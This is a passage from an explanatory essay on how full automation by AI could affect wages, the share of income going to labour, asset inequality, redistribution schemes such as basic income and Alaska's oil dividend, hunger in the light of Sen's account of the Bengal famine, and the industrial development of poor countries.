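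People's stated opinions favour human work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people judged art more valuable when its label said a human had made it. MIT Sloan describes research by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague that found the same preference for human work but no dislike of AI work. But when Samuel Goldberg of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and H. Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022, they concluded that buyers use AI images as substitutes for human ones.

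These results are consistent with each other if the extra value comes mostly from owning something unique, since a print can be the only one in the world while every copy of a story is the same. In that case, the results would be good news for a few artists, but we could infer little from them about nurses and teachers, who make up far more of Imas's relational sector. He admits that the evidence is thin. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and for the same service with one human step left in.

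### Trammell's horses

Trammell asked Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongol several centuries ago trying to forecast the effects of automation. The Mongol knows about horses, yogurt and tents, which machines might supply, and about singers, whom people want to be human. He might predict that people would soon have all the horses and yogurt they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. People did get far richer, but they spent the money on cars, antibiotics and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny share of it.

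In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, Trammell used horses to show what is wrong with measuring wealth as a single quantity. Five horses are better than one, but no number of them will give their owner what an ordinary American has today. If an economy produces only more horses, people will fairly soon have as many as they want. If somebody then invents the aeroplane, people who had been satisfied with their transport will want more from it.

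Imas replies that very rich people, who can buy any machine-made good they like, spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and personal service. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages. The world is hundreds of times richer now, yet the share it spends on human performers is still close to zero. The spending of the richest people in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money in 2026.

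The history of performers supports Trammell. Imas answers that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households could afford only the cheaper factory goods, and that care and teaching are a far larger category than singing. But sick people hire nurses for their skill as well as their company, so the growth of health care so far doesn't show how many patients would still pay for a human nurse if a robot were better at the job. Trammell says it "could go either way".

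Either outcome would leave something scarce. If people tire of machine-made goods, they will bid against one another for land and human company, as in the second row of Song's table. If new goods keep appearing, people will always want more than the machines can yet make. Everyone's basic needs could still be met in the second case, which is one sense of post-scarcity, but some of the new goods could be more than luxuries. For example, people who couldn't afford a drug that added twenty healthy years to life would suffer a serious loss.

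Better entertainment might leave people wanting nothing more. In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview, one host asked why a rich person would want anything beyond a perfect virtual world with computer characters to admire him. Imas answered that people want approval from other people, and that a firm could always sell them an item in the game that no one else could have. He conceded that his model would fail if people stimulated pleasure directly through wires in their brains, but he doesn't expect many to choose that. The other host thought that even contented people might want to explore the universe, which would use plenty of resources.

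### If the number of claimants grows

Families in the richest countries have had fewer children as they have grown wealthier, contrary to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in food. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Some small groups still grow quickly. North America's Amish population, now about 400,000, doubles roughly every twenty years, and at that rate would outnumber everyone now alive in under three centuries. Few groups have kept up such growth for so long, so population growth is a distant threat to abundance as long as only humans claim a share of it.

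Digital minds could multiply much faster. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined software copies of human brains that think, work and want things as people do. Employers could copy the best workers until wages barely covered the cost of running the computers. No energy supply would keep up with such growth for long. Ten thousand trillion watts, or about a million for each person alive, would run 500 trillion minds at 20 watts each. If their number doubled every month, a single mind would have that many copies in about four years. Musk's microsol is 38,000 times as much power, but the minds would outgrow it in another fifteen months.

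The economist Bryan Caplan summed up his more cheerful forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that people would have plenty while robots lived at subsistence. The writer Matthew Yglesias objected that this meant plenty for people who own capital and subsistence for those who live by working. He said that Marx had forecast this and that socialism, Marx's answer, was the right one. He added that if the robots were mere machines, people could share what the robots made and live as in *Star Trek*.

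Caplan replied on Econlib in May 2011 that people would own the machines and would resist losing them, perhaps by civil war. He agreed that anyone with only labour to sell would be poor. But he argued that in such a productive economy, even a token holding of other assets would make its owner rich by present standards, and a little charity would take care of everyone else.

A reader objected that rent on the land people need to live on would rise too. Suppose a woman owns shares worth 1,000 coins, the price of a small plot. The economy grows a thousandfold, and her shares are now worth a million. If people keep dividing their spending the same way, land prices in Song's model also grow a thousandfold, so the plot costs a million too. She can buy a thousand times as many refrigerators but still only one plot, and a neighbour who started with nothing can't buy any. Another reader thought that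 taller buildings, floating cities and online services would hold rents down. Caplan is probably right about manufactured goods, but his argument works for housing only if the second reader is also right.

How much digital minds would compete with people depends mostly on whether they could own property. A trillion robots with no wants or property would add to supply, and their owners would decide how much of it to share. If there were instead a trillion minds with legal rights, they would have to buy energy and space for their computers from whoever already owned them. This would enrich people with assets and raise prices for people without any. A law could require anyone who creates a mind to give it enough property to live on, but it would have to apply nearly everywhere, because a single country that allowed copying without this requirement could soon have more minds than the rest of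 the world.

A few owners who always want more could have a similar effect without any growth in numbers. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, where it pays for data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of capital save more than those who do, so in the long run they should end up with most of the wealth. In the past, heirs squandered such fortunes or foundations gave them away. Imas thinks this will continue, because people mostly seek wealth to win admiration and then spend it. Patel is less sure, because owners who lived much longer or left their money in a trust that only reinvested it might never spend it.

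### Would money lose its use?

Musk has said that money won't matter in 2036. It already hardly matters for some goods. Nobody pays to read Wikipedia, and few people in rich countries think about the cost of a glass of tap water. The same could become true of bread, clothes and electricity. Governments could hand them out, and Song finds that giving people the good itself is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of it. Musk may mean only that a person with a secure home and modest tastes could then go for months without worrying about money.

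But he also makes the much stronger prediction that money will become irrelevant. The village would still have a hundred households and room for only ten houses by the lake. It could allocate the ten places by auction, by lottery or by taking turns. It could also give every household the same number of non-tradable points to bid for the lakeshore. Song shows that equal points divide such a good best only if everyone cares about it equally. Otherwise, a family that dislikes the water would rather trade its points for something else with a family that loves it, and if the village allowed that, the points would start to work as money.

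The economist R. A. Radford saw a market develop when he was a prisoner of war in Italy and Germany. Each prisoner received roughly the same free rations and Red Cross parcels. Non-smokers first swapped their cigarettes for chocolate, and soon most goods in the camp had a price in cigarettes. The prisoners had no wages and hardly any property, but they used money because they wanted different things and there was not enough of everything.

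Most countries keep some scarce things, such as votes and kidneys, off the market, and a government could do the same with homes if voters wanted it to. Officials would then decide who got the lakeside homes, and people would compete for their favour instead of for money. Musk suggests that only watts and tonnes will matter to machines, but that would replace dollars with another kind of money.

If machine-made goods were cheap, people would therefore need money less for food and clothing and more for land, other people's time and the machines' latest inventions. In Song's economy with equal weights, rent on the fixed good takes nearly half of all income when machine-made goods are almost free. A tenant there could have nearly free food and still lose her home because she couldn't pay the rent.

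## Who receives the income when machines do the work

A tenant who owns no land or shares must pay her rent from wages, so her future depends first on how much she can still earn from her work once machines can do it too.

Suppose a clerk earns 30 coins an hour checking insurance claims, and a firm starts selling a program that does an hour of his work for 12 coins' worth of computing and electricity. His employer will now pay him no more than 12. If another job pays 20, he will take it, much as farmhands once left for the factories. Under full automation, a machine can do that job too, so he can't earn more in any job than a machine costs to do the same work.

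Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call this cost a ceiling on wages and calculate how long it might take to fall to the cost of staying alive. If the machine's cost halves every two years:

years = 2 × log₂ (cost of the machine / cost of living)

If the clerk needs 3 coins an hour to live, the ceiling falls to that level in four years. In about forty years, even a machine that now costs $1 billion would undercut a person who lives on $1,000.

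But the ceiling that machines put on wages can also stay high. A computer doing a clerk's work can't design a drug at the same time, so the cost of replacing the clerk includes the value of the other work the computer could have done.

### Wages measured in computing power

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, built a model around that cost in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing.

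He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with food, energy and science. Other work is supplementary because growth can continue without it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, including jobs people are relatively good at. If one of those jobs were left entirely to people, its output would stand still while everything else grew, until the job became worth spending computing power on. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it can't make them rich, because employers would automate it if the wage rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

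Suppose an economy has 100 workers, it takes 5 units of computing power to replace each one, and a unit produces 10 coins a day in its best other use. Each worker then saves his employer 50 coins' worth of computing a day, and earns 50 coins.

| | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in units | 500 | 49,500 |
| Total output per day | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Wage per worker | 50 | 50 |
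| Total wages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Labour share | 50% | 1% |

If these workers earned 40 coins a day before the machines came, their pay has risen by a quarter, even though nearly all income now goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income approaches zero, while wages settle at the value of the computing power that could replace the worker.

He also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to, so if their wages outside were lower than that, somebody could profit by moving them in. The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy,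 and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents combined would still rise. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but this is true only of people as a group, since many individuals own no land.

The labour share might not collapse quickly. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. By those figures, the computers matched between a thousand and a million brains. Even with the lowest estimate for the brain, computing power would have to double thirteen times to match the brains of everyone alive.

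How quickly wages changed would also depend on what was limiting automation. Wages would adjust gradually if AI could already do the work but computers were scarce. If computers were plentiful and the software was missing, a skill could suddenly lose much of its value when the software arrived. A surgeon might earn more than ever while only she could do the last part of an operation, then take a large pay cut as soon as a machine could do it too.

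### Trammell's partial dissent

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could make up for any lack of a human touch. Trammell, who debated human services with Imas, examined the opposite assumption in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a person whose satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person has and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so this person could live very well without other people's work. Yet if L stays at 1 for everyone, labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then the person has had enough of machine-made goods, and will pay almost nothing for more of them.

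Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate this possibility, but he still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. One reason is that enjoying human work takes time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were free, and better entertainment could likewise draw people away from concerts. Another reason, which he illustrated with the Mongol's horses, is that inventors keep giving people new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, although the company can limit its supply and many people love the taste. Armies, litigants and advertisers could also keep spending income on more machines to beat their rivals, without employing anyone.

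He supports this with the economist Joachim Hubmer's study of the United States. Richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised labour's share of income as the country grew richer, but it fell because firms found so many new uses for machines. The study is fair evidence about recent decades, when people were still needed throughout the supply chain, but it can't show what people would pay for human company once that was all workers had left to offer.

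Most workers might not benefit even if labour's share of income stopped falling. Trammell notes that the share could settle below 5%, or stay higher only because a few star entertainers earned enormous sums.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025) argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. If employers can add AI workers almost without limit, there will eventually be so many that one more worker, human or machine, adds very little to output. New technology could keep raising productivity for a time, but Barnett expects this growth to slow eventually.

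Trammell has shown that who receives the income depends on how people and machines combine. The table applies three of his formulas to an economy with 100 workers (L) in which the number of machines (K) rises from 100 to 10,000.

| | Output | Wage, if it starts at 100 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine simply replaces a worker | K + L | 100 | 50%, falling to 1% |
| Machines also make workers more productive | (√K + √L)² | 550 | 50%, falling to 9% |
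| Machines replace workers, and all of them share a fixed resource such as land | √(K + L) | 14 | 25%, falling to 0.5% |

The labour share collapses in all three cases, but the wage falls only in the third, where half of all income goes to whoever owns the fixed resource. Trammell points out that a worker need not become worthless once a machine can do his job for the price of some electricity, because that price would then reflect everything the machines could make with the electricity.

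Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Suppose investors can put money either into tools that people use, such as lorries with drivers, or into factories run entirely by robots. If the robot factories become more productive, investors will move money into them until lorries earn an equally high return. In a simple version of Trammell's formula, where workers and tools contribute equally to output, doubling the robots' productivity takes away three-quarters of the workers' tools and halves their wages. Better tools for people could offset this, but those tools would have to keep improving too.

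Barnett commented on Trammell's essay that the two seemed to agree. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic, because he took seriously the loss of tools as well as the shortage of land. Their remaining disagreement is therefore about how likely these conditions are.

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar farms on that land, at typical American solar output, would supply 24,000 watts, enough to run 1,200 computers as efficient as the brain. If each computer could do a farm worker's job, the worker could not earn enough to outbid the computers' owner for the land that feeds her. But giving everyone as much energy as Americans use would take only 2 to 4% of the world's land, and much of that could be desert. Solar farms would compete seriously with crops only if owners wanted far more power than that, and governments could still reserve land for food.

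Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Korinek and Juelfs answer that comparative advantage guarantees the secretary something useful to do, but not a living wage. Theories of trade take a country's workers as given, whether or not their pay covers their food. The lawyer can also now buy another machine for less than it costs to feed the secretary, whereas before, her only alternative to hiring him was to type the letters herself.

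Firms could still have customers if workers had no pay, because owners could buy the goods themselves or order more machines. An economy can grow for a long time on such orders. Low wages would leave many people unable to buy food, but production would not have to stop.

The effect on workers depends on whether wages fall faster than the cost of living. If a worker's pay drops from 30 coins to 3 and the food and housing she needs drop from 15 coins to 1, she can still support herself. Cheap robots would probably lower the price of food and clothing enough, but they would lower rent less reliably. Barnett and colleagues expect most people to prosper in any case because wages are not their only source of income, but this depends on how many people have other income.

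### The evidence from jobs so far

On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas said that a larger share of prime-age Americans had jobs than at any time except around 2000. He cited the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that AI had hardly any effect on the overall economy. Junior programmers were getting jobs more slowly than the earlier trend would suggest, which fits Brynjolfsson's finding that AI has a growing effect on entry-level work. About 60% of income still goes to wages. Economists disagree over whether that share has fallen in recent decades or only appears to have fallen because of changes in accounting.

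These figures don't test the models, because no industry is yet fully automated. Trammell pointed out that only about half the price of American computers and electronics goes to owners of capital, once suppliers' wages are included. The other half goes to workers, many of them far from the factory that assembles the product.

AI could affect workers unevenly over the next few years. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI raises output by 32% by 2030. Wages in jobs that consist mainly of thinking end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs grow faster. Such a loss might cause less political alarm than a sudden wave of dismissals. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared over about two decades from 1920. Many found other work at lower pay, and the change never looked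 like an emergency.

### Who owns the machines

Assets are divided far less equally than wages, partly because people can inherit them and add to them without limit. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of people receive 53% of the world's income and own about 75% of its wealth, while the poorest half receive 8% of the income and own 2% of the wealth. The Federal Reserve estimated that the richest 1% of US households held 31.7% of the country's household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, and the poorest half held 2.5%.

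In the following example, a hundred people have roughly the American distribution of assets. Their total income is 1,000 coins, of which 600 are wages. The richest ten earn 30% of the wages, the next forty earn 45% and the poorest fifty earn 25%.

| | Share of assets | Income now | Income if it all comes from assets | The same, with ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10 | 68% | 452 | 680 | 6,800 |
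| Next 40 | 29.5% | 388 | 295 | 2,950 |
| Poorest 50 | 2.5% | 160 | 25 | 250 |

When wages disappear, the poorest half's share of income falls from 16% to 2.5%, and the Gini coefficient rises from about 0.48 to 0.72. This rise is close to the gap between American income and wealth inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

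The last column partly supports Barnett and colleagues. If output grows more than 6.4-fold, the poorest half as a group has more income than before, even with no wages or government help. But this is an average, and people who own nothing or are in debt would still get nothing, however much output grew. The calculation also assumes that all assets earn the same return. Poorer families' wealth is more likely to be a car or part of a house than shares in a robot company, so the real distribution would probably be more unequal.

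### A hundredfold larger economy

If governments kept redistributing the same share of a hundredfold larger economy, as Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours, Americans might each receive more than $2 million a year. American output is about $90,000 per person, and taxes at all levels of government take about a quarter of that, or roughly $22,500.

By this arithmetic, the average person would be so rich that they would stay rich even if a government wasted most of the money. Rents would rise too, so $2 million would not buy a hundred times as much lakeshore, but it would buy more food and medicine than anyone needs. The argument depends on three assumptions, however.

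The economy must grow a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. That would take about eight to fifteen years at Binder's estimates for an economy run by robots, and about 156 years at 3% annual growth. Before then there could be a period when many people have lost their wages and the economy is not much larger. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the same quarter of output would come to about $30,000 per person, and the government would still have to pay for hospitals, schools and the army out of it. Trammell told Patel that he thought such a period was possible but unlikely to last, because machines that could replace so many workers should also make output grow fast. The exception would be machines that were only slightly cheaper than people. If a machine that costs 29 coins an hour replaces a clerk who earned 30, the employer saves 1 coin, far too little to make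 up for the clerk's lost pay.

Governments must also be able to tax the owners. Most countries now raise much of their revenue by taxing work. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 coins, of which 600 are wages and the rest is income from assets. A government that taxes wages at 35% and asset income at 15% collects 270 coins. If all the income then comes from assets and the rates don't change, it collects only 150. To keep its present share of output, it must raise the tax on asset income from 15% to 27%, and owners may try to move their assets abroad. In an economy a hundred times larger, even the 15% tax would bring in 15,000 coins, so growth on that scale could make up for a weak tax system. Growth of 50% would not be enough, because the same tax would bring in only 225 coins.

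Shulman himself proposes charging for natural resources, which he thinks would do little harm to the economy. Once land, energy or room for waste heat becomes the limit on growth, a government could auction the right to use it.

The remaining assumption is that governments will keep paying people whose work and taxes they no longer need. The $2 million figure is for the United States, and a tax in one country does not by itself help people in another.

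### Ways to share the income

Capital taxes and land taxes raise money, while a basic income distributes it. Trammell made this distinction on Patel's podcast because people often argue about both at once. A government could, for example, tax land and use the money to buy shares for everyone.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, while a negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and less as they earn more. Suppose the full negative income tax payment is 10,000 coins and shrinks by half a coin for each coin earned. Someone who earns nothing gets 10,000, and someone who earns 10,000 gets 5,000 on top, for a total of 15,000. A basic income of 10,000 combined with a 50% tax on earnings would leave both people with the same totals. The two schemes differ mainly in administration and in how large the government's budget appears. Korinek and Juelfs prefer a basic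 income if wages collapse, because there is little reason to single out people in need when nearly everyone needs support. They also oppose making the payments depend on work, because people would then spend their time on jobs that produce almost nothing.

Growiec and colleagues note that pilot schemes have mostly found little effect on how much people work, but that no country has made a basic income permanent. They call a basic income "neutral for inequality" before taking into account who pays for it. That is true only of the absolute gap between rich and poor, because equal payments reduce the ratio between their incomes. If one person has 10 coins and another has 90, giving each of them 50 more leaves the gap at 80, but the richer person goes from having nine times as much as the poorer one to a little over twice as much.

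A basic income can also fall behind the economy. If it starts at 10% of output per person and rises only with prices, while output grows by 30% a year, it will fall to about 0.7% of output per person after ten years. A law could tie the basic income to output or to income from capital, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower rise.

Universal basic capital avoids this problem, because a share in all the machines grows in value along with them. But if people could sell their shares, ownership would become concentrated again, as it did with Russia's vouchers. Imas prefers universal basic capital to a basic income because shareholders have property rights, whereas whoever wins the next election can change a basic income. He thinks the shares would be hard to choose, though, because a government might give everyone a stake in today's leading AI company that then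 loses its business to an unknown robot maker. A broad fund would reduce that risk. Shares also take years to build up an income, while a negative income tax can help people as soon as it becomes law, so Imas expects governments to need several schemes at once.

How much a government can raise from machine income also depends on what it taxes. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the computers and robots that run it, which are scarce by comparison. Revenue from a tax on the use of AI models would therefore fade over time, and only a tax on the hardware or its income would last. A consumption tax would also raise little from owners who reinvest most of their income. An owner who earns 1,000 coins, spends 10 and reinvests the rest would pay 5 coins under a 50% consumption tax,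 but 200 under a 20% tax on capital income.

Taxing capital discourages investment, though how much depends on the return. If a machine costs 100 coins and earns 8 a year, an investor who could earn 5 elsewhere won't buy it under a 50% tax, which leaves him with 4. If the machine earns 80, as a good robot might in a fast-growing economy, he will still buy it. The tax would still slow growth by taking money he could have spent on more robots. In an economy that doubles every 1.2 years when owners reinvest everything, a government that took half and spent it on people would lengthen the doubling time to about 2.4 years. The economy would then take about sixteen years to grow a hundredfold, rather than eight, but people would receive some of the income throughout that time.

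| | Who controls the payment | How easily a government can cancel it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The government, through its budget | Easily, by cutting it or letting it fall behind growth | Depends on the tax that pays for it |
| Negative income tax | The government, through the tax office | Just as easily | Depends on the tax; it may also discourage work |
| Universal basic capital | Each person, as a shareholder | With more difficulty, because it would have to take people's property | Small if the government buys the shares; larger if it seizes them |
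| Capital tax | The government, which decides how to spend it | Easily, and owners can threaten to leave | Discourages it, most where returns are low |
| Land or resource tax | The government, which decides how to spend it | Easily, though owners can't move the land | Very little, because the supply is fixed |

The land tax does best in the last column of the table, but at present it could not raise much money. Growiec and colleagues report that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and tax officials often struggle to separate the value of a site from that of the buildings on it. If rents take a growing share of income as machine-made goods become cheap, the tax could raise far more. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal to make companies buy permits before building robots or computers and to pay the proceeds to citizens. This works much like a capital tax but is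 harder to evade, because the owner has to pay before the machine exists.

Alaska has run one such scheme since 1982, paying a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, but prices more than tripled between 1982 and 2025. The fund has grown enormously over that time and is now worth more than $100,000 per resident, but the state now spends most of the money it withdraws on public services.

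Alaska's politicians also control the size of the payment. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend has to compete for money in the budget each year like any other programme. The state constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend, and no Alaskan owns a share of the fund.

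## What abundance would do for poor countries

Alaska pays its dividend only to Alaskans, and a basic income or a national share fund would normally benefit only people in its own country. Most of the world's poorest people live in countries that own few machines, so they would depend mainly on cheaper goods, whatever they could still sell, and help from abroad. Food already provides some evidence about the effect of cheaper goods, because farmers have long grown more than enough for everyone.

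### Hunger in a world with enough food

The world's food supply reached 3,016 kilocalories per person per day in 2023, passing 3,000 for the first time, according to *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). This counts food available to households, including what they throw away, but not the 35% of cereals that farmers feed to animals. FAO also estimates a minimum requirement, which Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement* (2026) describes as the energy that people who do little physical work need to stay at the lowest acceptable weight for their height. That minimum averages roughly 1,800 kilocalories a day worldwide, so equal shares of the food supply would give everyone about two-thirds more.

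Yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to a joint report by UNICEF and four other UN agencies. The share has fallen slowly from 8.6% in 2022 (UNICEF, 2026). Africa, with 309 million hungry people, now has more than any other continent for the first time (UN News, 2026). Even in Africa, the food supply is 2,556 kilocalories per person a day, well above the minimum.

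If each hungry person lacks 300 kilocalories a day, their combined shortfall is less than 1% of the world's food supply.

Machines could make food cheaper. Between 70% and 75% of what shoppers pay covers work done after the food leaves the farm, such as processing and transport, and robots might do much of that work. But income has recently mattered more than price. The cost of a healthy diet rose by about a quarter between 2021 and 2025, to $4.28 a day after adjusting for local prices, while the number of people who couldn't afford one fell from 2.97 billion to 2.69 billion. For many people, income must have risen faster than the price of food. In Africa, a healthy diet became less affordable, and two-thirds of people cannot afford one.

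### Sen and the Bengal famine

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve when there is food nearby. He defined starvation as some people not having enough to eat, whether or not there is too little food. He used "entitlement" to mean what a person can legally obtain by growing it, working or trading for it, inheriting it, or claiming it from the state.

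In one of his examples, a man owns a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella, which he had made from bamboo on his own land. If people stop buying umbrellas, the man may go hungry even though the baker has as much bread as before.

Sen's main case was Bengal, then part of British India, where a famine that began in 1943 killed between two and three million people. He calculated that the supply of rice and wheat per person was about 9% higher in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no comparable disaster. But heavy war spending had driven up prices. In Calcutta, the price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August.

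People who had to buy rice with money wages suffered most. Around the town of Bolpur, a labourer's daily wage in May 1943 bought only 24% as much rice as in December 1941, and a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut. Share-croppers received part of the harvest, which they could eat. From January 1943 to May 1944, 1.3% of peasant and share-cropping families became destitute, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers' families and 9.6% of fishing families. Meanwhile, official schemes guaranteed food to more than a million workers in Calcutta, where factories were supplying the war.

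Other scholars dispute Sen's account of the food supply. Bowbrick, in *The Bengal Famine*, points out that 1941 is a poor year for comparison because a bad harvest in December 1940 had already caused shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine. Sen has defended his figures, and in *The New York Review of Books* he called one accusation about his production data "blatantly false".

The Irish economic historian Ó Gráda (2010) argues in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* that Bengal really was short of food during the 1943 famine. Officials blamed hoarders and searched the countryside in June and Calcutta in August, but found almost no surplus. Ó Gráda puts most of the blame on the war cabinet in London, which would not divert enough ships to bring grain.

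The failed searches are strong evidence that Ó Gráda is right about the shortage. But his own comparison of 24 districts gives Sen some support, because death rates did not consistently rise most where farm output fell most. There was also grain outside Bengal, and the war cabinet offered 50,000 tons of Australian wheat as a "token shipment" when it could have sent more. On either account, people starved because they had nothing to exchange for food and no right to demand it.

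Robots could put a worker in the position of the Bolpur barber. Food would probably get cheaper this time, but he would still go hungry if the price of his labour fell faster. Sen noted that unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 was high enough to have caused widespread starvation without social security. The International Labour Organization estimates that fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries receive any social security benefit.

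### A decent life on 500 watts

The world also uses more energy than it would take to give everyone a decent life. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and Rao (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, started from a list of material needs. Each person would have enough food, clean water, clothing, schooling, health care and transport, and 15 square metres of living space. People over ten would have a phone, and each household a laptop. For each of 119 countries, the researchers multiplied these quantities by the energy needed to provide them using the most efficient technology available, including the energy to make buildings and vehicles.

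They concluded that by 2050 everyone could live like this on about 15 gigajoules per person a year, or nearly 500 watts. This is final energy, the energy that reaches users after losses such as those in power stations. The world now uses roughly 1,700 watts per person on the same measure. IIASA (2020), an Austrian research institute that took part in the study, reports that most of the 119 countries already use more than they would need, and that the heaviest users could cut consumption by nearly 95%.

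Solar farms as productive as a typical American one would need about 330,000 square kilometres, just over 0.2 percent of the world's land, to supply this much energy to everyone alive. Cochran's estimate of the land needed was therefore about right for everyone to live decently, but much too low for everyone to live as Americans do.

The 500-watt figure assumes that poor countries get the best equipment and that nobody uses much more energy than anyone else. *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* (Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues, 2021) found that some countries need four times as much energy per person as others to reach the same standard, because of differences in climate, diet, cities and transport. It also estimated that building the missing homes, clinics and roads by 2040 would take about 290 exajoules. That is less than the world uses in nine months, but many countries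 would have to expand their energy supply faster than they ever have.

*Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), which reviews 96 studies of this kind, also finds that providing the basics for everyone would take much less energy than better-off people already use beyond what a decent standard of living requires. On average, the world has therefore had enough energy for some time, but the average person in eastern Africa still has only about 140 watts of commercial energy.

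### Why extreme poverty fell

Economic growth has done far more for poor people than surpluses in other countries have. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to a little over 800 million in 2025, or from more than four people in ten to one in ten. China accounts for more than half of the fall.

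The economists David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay studied four decades of data from over a hundred countries. They found that the incomes of the poorest 40% rose, on average, as fast as everyone else's. Growth in average income accounted for about three-quarters of the differences in how much the poorest 40% gained, and redistribution and other changes in their share of income accounted for the rest.

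This record supports Cochran's view that producing more can end poverty, but it also shows that the production has to happen in poor countries themselves. China's poor gained because China grew, and that growth depended on their work and on a change in who controlled property. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the government broke up collective farms and let families keep or sell most of what they grew. American output more than doubled between 1990 and 2025, but this did little for people in Malawi. About two-thirds of extremely poor people now live in sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person has hardly grown for a decade.

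### The first rung of the ladder

*We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, asks what would happen if robots took away the usual way for poor countries to grow. Britain industrialised by making textiles, and almost every country that later became rich started the same way. Clothing factories need simple machines and many workers, and even very low factory wages can attract people whose alternative is subsistence farming. Countries then move on to more complicated products. Those that started later have grown faster, because they could import machines and know-how and sell to countries that were already rich. Japan grew faster than Britain had, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still.

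All of this depends on rich customers gaining something from cheap foreign labour. People may go on paying for a human yoga teacher, but they don't care who made their socks. If a robot can make socks for less, the column argues, it will take the whole market.

Factory work was already becoming a weaker route out of poverty before AI. The economist Dani Rodrik found that manufacturing's share of jobs peaked in countries such as Britain and Sweden when income per person was around $14,000, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seemed to have peaked at about $700. Rodrik called this "premature deindustrialisation". But manufacturing's share of jobs has risen in a number of African countries since about 2010, though mostly in small, unregistered workshops that export nothing.

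Rodrik and three colleagues also studied factories in Ethiopia and Tanzania. The larger firms were becoming more productive but hired few extra workers, while small firms hired people without becoming more productive. The large firms used almost as much machinery per worker as firms in the Czech Republic, a far richer country. To match the quality and price of foreign goods, they needed equipment designed for places where labour is expensive. Automation in rich countries can therefore reduce factory jobs in Ethiopia even if Ethiopian factories never use robots.

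### Can a robot undercut a Bangladeshi seamstress?

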